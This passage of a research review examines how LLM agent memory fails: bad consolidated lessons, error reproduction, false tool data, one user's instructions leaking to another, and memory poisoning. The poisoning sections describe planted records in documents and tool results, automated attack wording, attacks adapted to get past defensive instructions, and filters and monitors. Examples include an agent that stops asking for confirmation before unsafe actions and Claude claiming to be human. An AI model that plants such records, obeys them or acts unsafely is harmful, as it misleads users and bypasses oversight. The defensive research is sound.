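According to the paper's caption, every model fell to or below its score without memory, but Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its own. Measuring the drop from the best score also exaggerates the decline. The best of several noisy scores is partly luck, so a later score would tend to be lower even if the memory had not changed. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its starting score. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost 11 puzzles from their peaks, which is harder to explain by chance.

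A broader test of seven published memory systems has the same problem. All seven declined from their peak in at least one setting, but a decline measured this way can never be negative, so the sizes of the declines are more informative. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the systems lost 6 to 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 4 to 20 with Sonnet 5. In the online shop, they lost 6 to 21 points with GPT-5.4-mini and at most 8 with Sonnet 5.

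Context length is not the main cause. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with unrelated, unsolved puzzles lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by less than 4 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

Long runs do not always end in collapse. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, ran agents through 5,000 simulated crafting tasks. Three memory designs with a size limit showed no sudden drop in success rate with either model tested. A fourth design put its whole memory store into every prompt. With GPT-5.4-mini, its success rate had been only 4% to 8% for some time, then fell to zero once the prompt exceeded the model's input limit. Each design had only one run per model, so the study could have missed a slow decline.

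Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea that memories fail because their entries become too alike to tell apart. They examined 805 saved copies of agents' memories from 13 systems. The average similarity of the entries did not rise before accuracy fell, although only seven runs allowed that comparison.

### Wrong grouping, lost conditions and overfitting

Dylan Zhang and colleagues identify three ways consolidation produces bad lessons. The first is wrong grouping, where the model draws one lesson from tasks that need different methods. The puzzles came from six families, each with a different rule for which shapes change. In one family, for example, the largest shapes change, and in another, the shapes inside a frame do. When the model had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, it often merged different families. When it could keep whole examples instead, it took 568 puzzles to store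 some from all six families. Models that must write a lesson after every task have to group their experience long before they have seen enough of it.

The second cause is that lessons lose the conditions under which they hold, as when the accounts agent drops the word "British". The researchers tested this on a sequence of 15 science tasks. One version of the agent wrote lessons from the current task only, and another kept consolidating everything it had seen. The consolidating version scored 203 points lower in total. According to a language model's review of the lessons, it also accumulated overgeneralised ones about five times as fast.

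The third is overfitting, where a lesson preserves accidental details of the examples. After many updates on a single family of puzzles, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. One lesson printed in the paper shows how this can happen. For puzzles that combine two grids into one, the lesson is to recolour every shape from the first grid in a single colour. But the puzzle generator can pair this family with any of seven changes, such as mirroring or moving the shapes, and the lesson would be wrong for those.

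A single bad lesson can lower an agent's success rate. In the online shop, one stored workflow made the agent click "Next" repeatedly when it should have bought the product. Removing only that workflow from memory raised the success rate.

The researchers also tried to find which part of the updating process causes the damage. They had GPT-5.4 update its memory after every puzzle but restricted what it could see or change.

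| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add, edit and delete lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without memory, the model scored 38.6%. The paper calls editing the most damaging step, but its table equally supports the view that seeing old lessons while writing new ones does the most damage. Forbidding edits while still allowing deletions gained 21 points, and hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add new ones gained 20. The three restricted versions behind these gains appear to have been run only once each, so the one-point difference doesn't show which change helped more.

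Hiding old lessons probably helped because a mistaken lesson could no longer influence the next one. When updates came after every eight puzzles, hiding old lessons did not help, perhaps because errors had fewer updates in which to build up. Even the best version of the lessons scored below the stored solutions, so some information was already lost when the model first turned a solution into a lesson.

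### Raw trajectories compared with lessons

If rewriting loses information, an agent might do better to keep its trajectories. Dylan Zhang and colleagues compared an agent that kept shortened trajectories, without merging them, with three systems that turn trajectories into lessons. The table shows success rates on household chores, averaged over four repeats.

| Model | No memory | Trajectories | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
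|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.6% | 91.1% | 75.3% | 69.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.5% | 81.9% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 48.2% |

Trajectories won clearly here, but in AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with lessons from ACE, scoring 74%, compared with at most 70% for any version of the trajectories. The paper's comparison also favours trajectories, because it includes six versions of them and counts a lesson system as beaten if any of the six scores higher.

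The trajectories for the household chores came from expert demonstrations, whereas real agents usually have to learn from their own attempts. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested that case in the ten-round experiment described in the previous section. Agents that stored only their attempts succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for those that stored only lessons and 49.3% for those that stored both. Storing only lessons and storing both each did worse than storing only attempts in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites another benchmark in which putting recent history directly into the context beat several purpose-built memory systems.

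These averages mix useful lessons with harmful ones. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, separated them by removing one entry at a time. They broke each memory into single claims and defined the contribution of a claim a as

Δ(a) = average of [score with the full memory − score with a removed]

The average covers later tasks on which the agent would have seen the claim. A claim counted as harmful if the 95% confidence interval for Δ(a) lay entirely below zero. About 2.5% of claims with no effect would meet this criterion by chance. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three series of tasks, 12% to 13% of claims counted as harmful for Mem0, 19% to 23% for ACE, and 26% to 33% for two systems that write skills.

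Mem0 mainly stores facts, so the ranking may mean that facts are safer to reuse than instructions, although the four systems differ in other ways. The method can also miss harmful claims, because removing one copy of bad advice changes little if the memory contains another. Some of the harmful claims that Huang and Ma examined closely relied on information that the agent would not have in a later task, and others had gone out of date.

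### How a deleted lesson can come back

Deleting a faulty lesson may not remove the error. Suppose the accounts agent has stored the false lesson "This supplier writes dates with the month first" and has used it to pay several invoices. Someone then deletes the lesson but leaves the trajectories, which show the agent reading the month first and the payment tool confirming each payment. The next time the agent consolidates its experience, it may well draw the same lesson from them.

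Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. Unlike in error propagation, the faulty record can be gone and the error still returns, because it shaped the attempts the agent learns from.

Their evidence for this is indirect. For each lesson, they recorded which older lessons were in the context during the attempts it was based on, and called these its parents. They flagged a lesson as suspect if agents had retrieved it at least three times and succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often with it than without it. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged than lessons without one, by as much as 55 percentage points.

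Task difficulty could also explain this association. An agent retrieves lessons that match the task, so even a sound lesson about a hard type of task will have a low success rate, as will lessons drawn from attempts at the same tasks. The paper also gives no counts for the groups and states that the analysis cannot establish cause. A direct test would insert a wrong lesson, let the agent work with it, delete it and count how often it reappeared, with a correct lesson as the control.

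A small experiment tests the first step, from lesson to behaviour. GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of right and wrong skills for 30 AppWorld tasks, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted the tasks with each set. It completed 40% of them with the right skills, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. That is about one fewer task with the wrong skills than with none, so most of the difference between right and wrong skills came from the right ones helping.

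### Discarding lessons after use

To stop faulty lessons from accumulating, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose a design they call Anti-Persistence, in which agents write lessons for the task at hand and then discard them. The agent permanently stores only its attempts, their outcomes and a log of how well each way of using those attempts worked. For a new task, it can use similar attempts directly as demonstrations or turn them into temporary guidance, such as a strategy drawn from successes or warnings drawn from failures. It chooses mainly according to what worked on similar tasks.

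Anti-Persistence had an average success rate of 59.9%, 6.4 points above storing attempts alone, and needed the fewest model calls on average. It scored highest in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and both exceptions involved Gemma-4-31B. On household chores, Reflexion, an older method that stores the model's written reflections on its attempts, scored 98.0%, while Anti-Persistence scored 97.3%. On science experiments, storing both attempts and lessons scored 56.3%, while Anti-Persistence scored 54.1%. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

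Part of the advantage over the other memory designs may come from choosing how to use the attempts, a step the others lacked. A narrower comparison changed only whether the agent discarded its guidance or stored it. Agents that discarded it did better in all four settings. Llama-4-Scout gained 28 points on household chores and 12 in the online shop, while the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next gained 3 and 7. This is good evidence that keeping the lessons did harm in these settings, but it doesn't show that the harm came from lessons reproducing themselves. Agents may simply do better with advice written for the current task than with advice written for an old one.

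Another result fits that simpler explanation. In the online shop, having GPT-5.5 review new lessons before Qwen3-Coder-Next stored them raised the success rate of an agent with only lessons in its memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even lessons that a capable reviewer has approved can lower an agent's success rate when it has better material available. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

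Anti-Persistence does not completely break the loop. Temporary guidance affects what the agent does, and the agent stores the resulting trajectory, so a mistaken strategy can still influence later ones. The agent also has to work out even reliable lessons again each time. An alternative is to keep lessons but link each one to the attempts it came from, as in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, though a link only helps if the agent uses it to check the lesson.

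### Errors that survive the rewriting

Consolidation also gives a model the chance to notice and remove errors in its material. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested this with an agent that rewrites its text memory every night. The researchers corrupted 40% of the material, either with random text or by changing details to plausible wrong ones. With random text, the rewritten memory from one run contained 112 notes marking content as corrupted, although nobody had told the model to expect corruption. The rewritten memory contained one such note when the corruption consisted of wrong details.

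The agent's accuracy fell by 8 points overnight when the material was clean, 14 when it contained random text and 21 when it contained wrong details. When an answer appeared in several places and at least one copy was intact, the agent answered 79% of questions correctly if the other copies were random text, but only 40% if they contained wrong details. A correct copy therefore gives little protection when the material also contains a plausible error. The accounts agent's misread dates are errors of this kind, since 6 May looks as reasonable as 5 June.

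Rewriting can also hide a problem from the software that checks memory. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated 200 pairs of online discussions between agents running on GPT-4o-mini. In each pair, the first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both, and each read a running summary of the discussion and the message it was answering.

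An automatic classifier scored texts for toxicity from 0 to 1, with a warning threshold of 0.5. Every summary scored below the threshold, and summaries of conversations with a hostile start averaged 0.085. Yet the later replies averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The next agent might read only that participants strongly disagree, which contains no insult but is enough for it to infer that it is entering a quarrel.

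It is uncertain how much of this effect comes from the summaries, because the later agents also read the message they were answering. When the researchers hid that message, the difference in toxicity was 0.097 on one measure and only 0.012 on another. The effect also varied by model. Even when agents could read both the summary and the message, the difference on the first measure was 0.015 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.140 for GPT-4o-mini.

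Removing hostile text before the model summarised it reduced the difference to less than 0.001, while cleaning the finished summary left it at 0.086 or more. The comparison is somewhat biased towards early cleaning, because early cleaning also removed hostile text from the messages that later agents read directly. Whether the summaries were faulty is also debatable, since a summary that reports a quarrel is accurate, and removing all trace of the quarrel would make the memory less accurate.

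An agent's memory can also pick up a bias from the evaluator that scores its work. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had an agent write four answers to each open question and store the one an evaluator scored highest. One evaluator favoured long answers. A second agent then answered new questions with that evaluator's top-scored answers in its memory, and Liu measured how far its scores shifted from those of an agent whose memory came from an unbiased evaluator.

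With an older DeepSeek chat model, the shift was 13.2, where 0 means no difference. With the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was exactly 0. Liu concludes that newer models are immune, but an exact zero is suspicious because the two sets of answers would also have identical scores if the test couldn't detect any effect of memory. The comparison between models used only six evaluation questions, and Sonnet 4.6 was run only once.

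An evaluator that favoured appeals to authority, such as "studies show", had no effect in 15 controlled runs. The abstract also reports a shift of 11.45 for this bias, but that figure comes from a single exploratory run that Liu could not replicate.

Consolidation reduced the length bias in the older model by 84%, from 13.2 to 2.0. A summary is shorter than the text it replaces, so it removes much of the extra length regardless of what the evaluator preferred. Summarising would not remove a content bias in the same way. In Liu's test, it raised the density of appeals to authority from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words, because the summaries kept those phrases and cut the text around them.

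## Experiments with false tool results and hostile memory records

Most of the bad records in the previous two sections came from the agent's own work, but an agent also picks up errors from the tools it calls, the documents it reads and the people it works for. Suppose the accounts agent reads the British invoice correctly, but the supplier's payment portal wrongly gives the due date as 6 May. If the agent trusts the portal, it pays on the wrong day, and if it stores that date, later tasks can retrieve it.

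### Financial advice based on false data

In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested how false tool data affects agents that recommend shares. They ran seven models twice through 23-step financial advice conversations with ten users. At each step, the agent looked up market data and news and ranked three to five shares out of ten. The tools returned the original data in one run and false data in the other. The false data reversed the risk scores, so Tesla's changed from 5, the highest, to 1. It also included misleading headlines, altered price statistics and a risky fund presented as safe.

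With false data, 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model, included at least one share too risky for the user's stated tolerance. The range was already 46% to 78% with correct data, so the first figures overstate the effect of the false data. One unsuitable share was enough for a turn to count, and the agent had only ten shares to choose from. The contamination was also deliberately extreme, and a simple comparison with a reference list would have caught the reversed scores.

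A standard measure of recommendation quality missed the change almost entirely. It is called NDCG:

NDCG = DCG / (highest possible DCG), where DCG = Σ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1)

Here rel(k) is an expert rating of the share in position k, so a list scores well if it puts highly rated shares near the top. The ratings are the same for every user. Amazon, a risky share, has a similar rating to Verizon, a safe one, so replacing Verizon with Amazon in a cautious investor's list hardly changes the score. With false data, the models scored on average between 99% and 125% of what they scored with clean data. When Wu and colleagues set the rating to zero for any share too risky for the user, the range fell to 51% to 74%.

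Ordinary scores show the damage when a task has a right answer. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), false tool results lowered the success rates of three data-analysis agents from 92–99% to 59–67%.

None of the financial agents explicitly questioned the reliability of its tools in 1,563 contaminated turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the reversed scores in about 5 of its 230 turns but used them anyway. A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, tried several checks. Asking the agent to verify its own advice failed because it checked the advice against the same false data. Comparing the data with the model's own knowledge flagged the tampering in at least 99% of one leading model's turns, but the model's advice was no more suitable. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports a more encouraging result, that models correct planted facts on their own when the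 facts conflict with their knowledge. Models may be less willing to overrule a tool whose purpose is to supply current data.

### Current data and stored state

False data can harm an agent's current decision, or it can leave something in memory that harms later ones. Wu and colleagues separated these two effects in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the current data was false but the memory came from a clean run, 94.8% of turns included an unsuitable share, compared with 92.6% when both were contaminated. The false current data was therefore enough to produce essentially all the violations.

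They also scored how far the agent's rankings moved from those of the clean run, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.384 when both the current data and the memory were contaminated, 0.314 with only the current data contaminated and 0.186 with only the memory contaminated. The 0.186 may not be an effect of the contaminated memory at all, because two runs of the commercially hosted models on clean data already differed by 0.174 to 0.230. Misleading headlines alone, which the paper treats as a realistic threat, moved the rankings by 0.176, which is also within that range.

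Memory had few ways to cause harm in this design because it held only up to five recent recommendations and the user's risk tolerance, goals and constraints, which were chosen from fixed lists. It had no field for the claim that Tesla is safe, and the tools supplied that claim again at every step. By contrast, the accounts agent's memory could hold "payment due 6 May" as text, and that record would remain after someone had fixed the portal. So although the study is good evidence that false data does harm without memory, it is weak evidence that memory adds little to that harm.

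### One user's instructions applied to another

*No Attacker Needed* (Tiankai Yang, Jiate Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how information that is right for one user can be wrong for another, using two GPT-4o agents that each served several users. One agent wrote code to query hospital databases and kept past questions and solutions in a shared memory. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where it could see its whole history with every user.

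In one example, a user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. A colleague later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets an answer based on the first user's definition. Other instructions changed how the agent processed data (such as rounding costs) or carried out a task (such as leaving out messages with links when counting a user's activity).

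The researchers wrote 34 such instructions and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent could solve without it. The instruction changed the result in 60% and 71% of runs on the two hospital databases and in 57% on Slack. The researchers designed the instructions to cause errors and chose tasks likely to be affected, so these rates do not estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. On one database, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers, so a user would have had little warning.

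As a defence, a model rewrote each interaction before storage to remove anything specific to the user. If it could not separate the specific part from the reusable part, it stored nothing, which loses some useful experience. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the hospital databases. The rewriting removed the instruction from the text but left it in the stored program code, which the agent then copied. Early cleaning also worked well on the hostile discussions that Wang and colleagues simulated, where the memory contained only text.

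### Safety as memory accumulates

An agent may also become less safe just because it remembers more. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Remembering More, Risking More* with office assistants that had processed thousands of harmless messages for a medical practice or a university registrar, and with email from the energy company Enron. Counting violations over time would not isolate the effect of memory, because the messages also change. For example, Enron's email became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

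The researchers therefore saved a copy of the agent's memory every 200 messages and put the same 40 requests to each copy. They attributed a violation to memory if the agent replied unsafely with memory and safely without it, and if the unsafe content matched something it had retrieved. An example would be an assistant answering one diabetic patient with details from another's file.

Violations generally became more common as memory grew. In the medical and university tests, the violation rate reached 30% to 50% of requests with memory systems that searched widely through old records, but often stayed at 10% to 20% with a system that favoured recent ones. The trend remained when the order of the messages was shuffled. These rates are a poor guide to normal use, because the requests came from a set that had already caused violations in a pilot run.

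The trend is less certain than the paper suggests. A language model judged the replies, and a human check of 855 pairs confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations it had attributed to memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such false alarms raise the rate equally at every stage and so cannot create a trend. But the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe replies written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. If memory makes false alarms more likely, more memory might make them more likely still. In the human labels, 21% of replies were unsafe with memory and 10% without, which supports a basic effect but doesn't establish that it grows with more memory.

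In a second experiment, the researchers gave programming assistants files containing unique dummy passwords and checked whether these appeared in the output, so they didn't need a judge. Before each of 20 tasks, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer records. Leaks became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform, though GPT-5.4's 10% on one platform is only two leaks in 20 tasks. The researchers think that routine work with settings and services makes handling passwords seem normal. A longer context alone might have the same effect, so testing their explanation would require a control with unrelated text of the same length.

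They also built a monitor that checks the retrieved records before the model replies. It caught 97% of violations in the medical test and 98% in the university test. Their reported scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were correct in the first test and two-fifths in the second, so software that blocked every flagged record would also block many harmless ones.

A single saved note can lead an agent to act unsafely in a later task. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user lets an agent delete some test results and tells it not to check first. The agent saves the note "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", which leaves out the condition that made the instruction reasonable, much like the overgeneralised lessons that consolidation produces. In the paper's printed examples, agents without such a note never took the unsafe action in a later high-stakes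 task, while agents with one took it in all ten runs. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

### How memory poisoning works

Memory poisoning relies on the same process, but someone plants the record on purpose. The attacker usually has no direct access to the memory. An ordinary user can influence what a shared agent stores by talking to it, and the author of a web page, email or document can do so when the agent reads it. The record then has no effect until a later task retrieves it, possibly weeks afterwards and for a different person. For the attack to work, three things have to happen:

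P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(followed | retrieved)

If each of the attack's three steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about half the time. Published success rates vary partly because some cover only one of these steps.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three in six recent models, assuming that the user gives the assistant a document containing the attacker's text. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored false memories about the user's preferences, beliefs and similar matters in 99.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2%. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. These figures depend heavily on the attacker's effort. An automated search produced the wording used here, while a simpler attack from earlier work succeeded less than 5% of the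 time on GPT-5.5 and never on Sonnet 4.6.

The assistants retrieved the planted memory for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. When a related request led to retrieval, the models followed the memory in 42% to 89% of cases. With all three steps combined, the attack succeeded for related requests in 41% to 74% of ordinary conversations and 3% to 66% of agent tasks. For unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 5% of the time.

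Pulipaka and colleagues also tested instructions telling the model not to form memories from outside documents. The best version cut storage of the planted memories to at most 6.2% in every model. When they adapted the attack to these instructions, storage of preferences and beliefs rose to 64.6% in Kimi-K2.6 and 15.2% in GPT-5.5 but stayed at zero in Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the instructions in place, the assistants still saved memories when users asked them to, but the test of this did not cover useful information they might otherwise have saved from documents.

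### Filters on new records

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of defences on 1,227 cases and ten models. Some cases used a single false record. Others split the false information among several records that each looked harmless, or used a dormant record that mattered only in a particular situation. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response, averaged over the models, and its accuracy without an attack.

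| Defence | Accuracy without attack | All attacks | Single record | Divided among records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storage | 93.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges new records | 93.8% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Several defences combined | 93.8% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
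| Standard filter for improbable text | 61.3% | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |

Most of the defences reduced accuracy only slightly, but the filter for improbable text seriously impaired normal work and stopped hardly any attacks. The consistency check blocked most single false records but was less effective against the other two kinds. It judges each record when the agent stores it, before the combination or situation that makes those records harmful has arisen. The test favours the attacker, because Gao and colleagues wrote each later question to retrieve the planted record.

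### Competition from legitimate records

Planted records are much less effective when the memory also holds correct ones. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, retested an attack originally reported to succeed more than 70% of the time on most datasets. The attack is meant to make a hospital-records agent return one patient's data when asked about another. Starting from an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.7% and zero. Llama still accepted nearly all the planted instructions, so the correct examples seem to have outweighed them.

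Retrieving ten records at a time instead of three brought the success rates back up to 38% and 27%. The memory then held six correct records and four planted ones, so retrieving ten meant retrieving every record. A real hospital's memory would be far larger, which should make the attack harder, but the experiment covered only one pair of patients and one question.

Sunil and colleagues also tested a defence that gives every new record a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate records, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, 54 of them planted. All 82 had the highest possible score, so a stricter threshold would not have helped.

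In *MemoryDojo*, David Yang, Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of competition. They added a hostile instruction to a single tool result and followed it through later tasks in five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna. When all the tasks came from one field, such as banking, the agent carried out the instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks. Tailoring the wording to each memory system raised this to between 9% and 46%.

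The researchers then mixed tasks from different fields and first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The agent carried out the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and every system did better than in the same test without the conversations. In Letta, which had been among the most vulnerable, the rate dropped from about 15% to zero. Memora had the 5.3% rate, but 45% of its runs had at least one affected task because a run contained about 20 later tasks on average.

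The memory system's design also partly filtered out the original instruction. Mem0, which stores extracted facts, left it out of memory in 39% of the single-field runs. Graphiti stored it in nearly all of those runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks.

Planted instructions also spread much like the errors that Xiong and colleagues studied. After carrying out an instruction, the agent could store a new record of having done so. In the single-field test, in between 18% and 40% of the cases where a later task retrieved the instruction, at least one of the retrieved records came from a later write to memory rather than the original one.

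### What planted records share with honest mistakes

An agent that follows a bad record can go on to produce more bad records, whether the first was planted or an honest mistake. The main difference is that an attacker can choose a planted record's topic and word it to resemble the requests it is meant to affect. Pulipaka and colleagues found that related requests retrieved the planted memory at least five times as often as unrelated ones. An attacker can also revise a record until it passes a filter.

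An agent's own mistakes can match later tasks by accident, as the misread invoice did, and a growing memory may affect them differently from planted records. A single planted record becomes harder to retrieve as correct ones accumulate around it. But an agent that always reads dates as month first adds another wrong record with every ambiguous invoice, so its mistakes accumulate as its memory grows. Sunil and colleagues and David Yang and colleagues report falling attack success rates, which are reassuring about isolated attacks but not about systematic errors.

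Knowing where a record came from does little to guard against an agent's own mistakes, but it can help when several users share a memory. Tiankai Yang and colleagues suggest labelling each record with the user and task it came from, and rechecking it before applying it to another user. Such a label could keep an agent from wrongly applying one user's honest and correct instruction to someone else.

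## Reports from agents and assistants in real use

Reports from real use can show that a failure happens when nobody has arranged it. But it is hard to tell from them whether an error in the agent's memory caused the failure. Researchers can run the same agent again without the error, while people using agents in practice rarely do. They usually have one run, and if it goes badly, they can't tell whether it would have gone just as badly with an empty memory. The reports also give little idea of how common a failure is, because people write up the runs that surprised them and seldom count the ones that went smoothly.

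### Gemini and the missing tea

In March 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began livestreaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants a special item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model several times played as if it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

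The agent kept a list of goals, three main ones and several lesser ones. About every 100 turns, a summary replaced the recent messages, and every 1,000 turns the software compressed the summaries again. *Gemini 2.5* does not trace the tea through this system, but the design suggests how the belief could last:

1. Gemini remembers the remake from its training and concludes that the guard wants tea.
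2. It makes finding the tea a goal.
3. It searches and finds nothing, which doesn't prove the item is missing, because the tea could be somewhere it hasn't looked.
4. The next summary records that it is still looking for the tea and leaves out most of what happened during the search.
5. The goal and the summary now agree, so Gemini plans another search.

Google uses the term "context poisoning" for misinformation that gets into many parts of a model's context, such as the goals and the summary. It often takes a very long time to undo, and the model may "ignore common sense and repeat the same incorrect statement". In one example, the model planned to walk in and out of a house to try to make a guard move.

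Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the play, using the same context as the agent, and tried to point out hallucinations. Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), adds that the reviewer's suggestions came from its training and could often be wrong. A reviewer trained on the same remake may well make the same mistake about the tea. Google lists the reviewer as one source of the agent's fixations.

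*Gemini 2.5* does not explain how the agent gave up on the tea. The agent must have got past the guard eventually, since it finished the game after 813 hours. Zhang was still developing the software during this run and sometimes intervened. For instance, he told the agent that it had to talk to one character twice, and according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, he limited its use of escape items. He may therefore have caused some of the agent's recoveries.

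For a second run, Zhang wiped the agent's memory and told it to disregard what it knew about the game and play as a newcomer. According to Google, this at least partly worked. The agent avoided several hallucinations from other Pokémon games, though it may also have lost some useful knowledge. The second run took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. But it also used a newer version of the model and had the finished software from the start, so the time saved doesn't measure the instruction's effect.

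The instruction addressed the source of the belief, the model's training. Deleting the goal and the summaries would have removed the belief from the agent's notes, but Gemini could have made the same mistake the next time it met the guard. Zhang could have tested how much the notes mattered by copying the agent while it was stuck, clearing the goals and summaries in one copy, and watching whether that copy went looking for tea again.

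Google also noticed that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. It calls this anecdotal. This fits the experiments in which models imitate their own earlier output, but a stuck agent may repeat itself however long its history is. Summarising more often would leave less to imitate, but each summary can drop the evidence against a false belief. Gemini's first run took 106,505 steps, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a viewer's account from December 2025. At one summary per 100 steps, that would be more than 1,000 summaries.

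### Claude's notes in the same game

That viewer was mainly following a different stream, in which David Hershey of Anthropic had successive Claude models play *Pokémon Red*, a sister version of the game, using simpler software. Claude's long-term memory consists of notes that it writes and edits itself. The viewer judged that one false assumption in a note could set Claude Opus 4.5 back for days, while a good note let it repeat an earlier route competently.

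The same unnamed viewer described the rest of the run in *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, edited by Julian Bradshaw and published after a later model won in May 2026.

| Part of the game | Steps taken by Opus 4.5 | What the viewer observed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the Silph Co. building | about 29,000 | Mostly smooth, with some long delays |
| Silph Co. building | just over 50,000 | Ignored items on the ground, including the key it needed, and lost track of the floors |
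| Safari Zone | about 8,000 | Searched systematically and took good notes |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | Could not relate switches to barriers, and kept writing down mistakes |

False notes may have prolonged Opus 4.5's stay in the mansion, but it didn't understand the switches and would probably have struggled with blank notes too. In the Silph Co. building, it often failed to see the key or mistook it for a character, so poor vision could account for much of the delay. The Safari Zone has different puzzles, so the quick trip through it doesn't show how much good notes helped.

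Claude also lost notes that it needed. In an earlier run, it made all its Pokémon faint to escape from a cave, which sent it back to a nearby Pokémon Center. According to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, it wrongly believed that it had got through the cave and deleted all its notes on it. A reader's comment on *A Year Late* describes a similar loss by Opus 4.6, which had noted what a certain kind of switch looked like. The note helped with later puzzles until Claude removed it while tidying its memory. In both cases, anyone who inspected the memory afterwards would have found that notes were missing but not that any were false.

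With Opus 4.7, the viewer saw Claude correct a mistake using a tool Hershey had added for storing screenshots. In one town, Claude mistook the Pokémon Center for the shop because of its blue roof and walked past it. When Claude later came to the real shop, which had "Mart" on its sign, it went back to its stored screenshot and concluded that the earlier building was probably the Pokémon Center. The screenshot made this correction possible because it preserved the evidence as well as Claude's interpretation, whereas a note reading "shop found" would have preserved only the interpretation.

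Opus 4.7 finished the game, but this is weak evidence that better notes were the reason. It could also see the switches that had stopped Opus 4.6 and press more buttons in a single step. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* acknowledges that nobody knows how the older models would have done with the newer software. Correct notes were not always enough. In one puzzle, Claude's notes and screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but it took Claude nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing a boulder that way.

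*On Getting Unstuck* also reports that Opus 4.7, when asked about Claude's troubles with the game, answered that the common theme was writing down a false belief and then acting as though it were true. This adds little to the viewer's account, because a model in an ordinary chat has no memory of those games and was presumably drawing on what people had written about them.

### A shopkeeper and a card player

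An agent that runs a business is closer to our accounts agent. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its tools included one for taking notes (Willison, *Project Vend*). Anthropic concluded that the agent made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. It lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, according to Anthropic's account of the project's second phase, *Project Vend* (2025).

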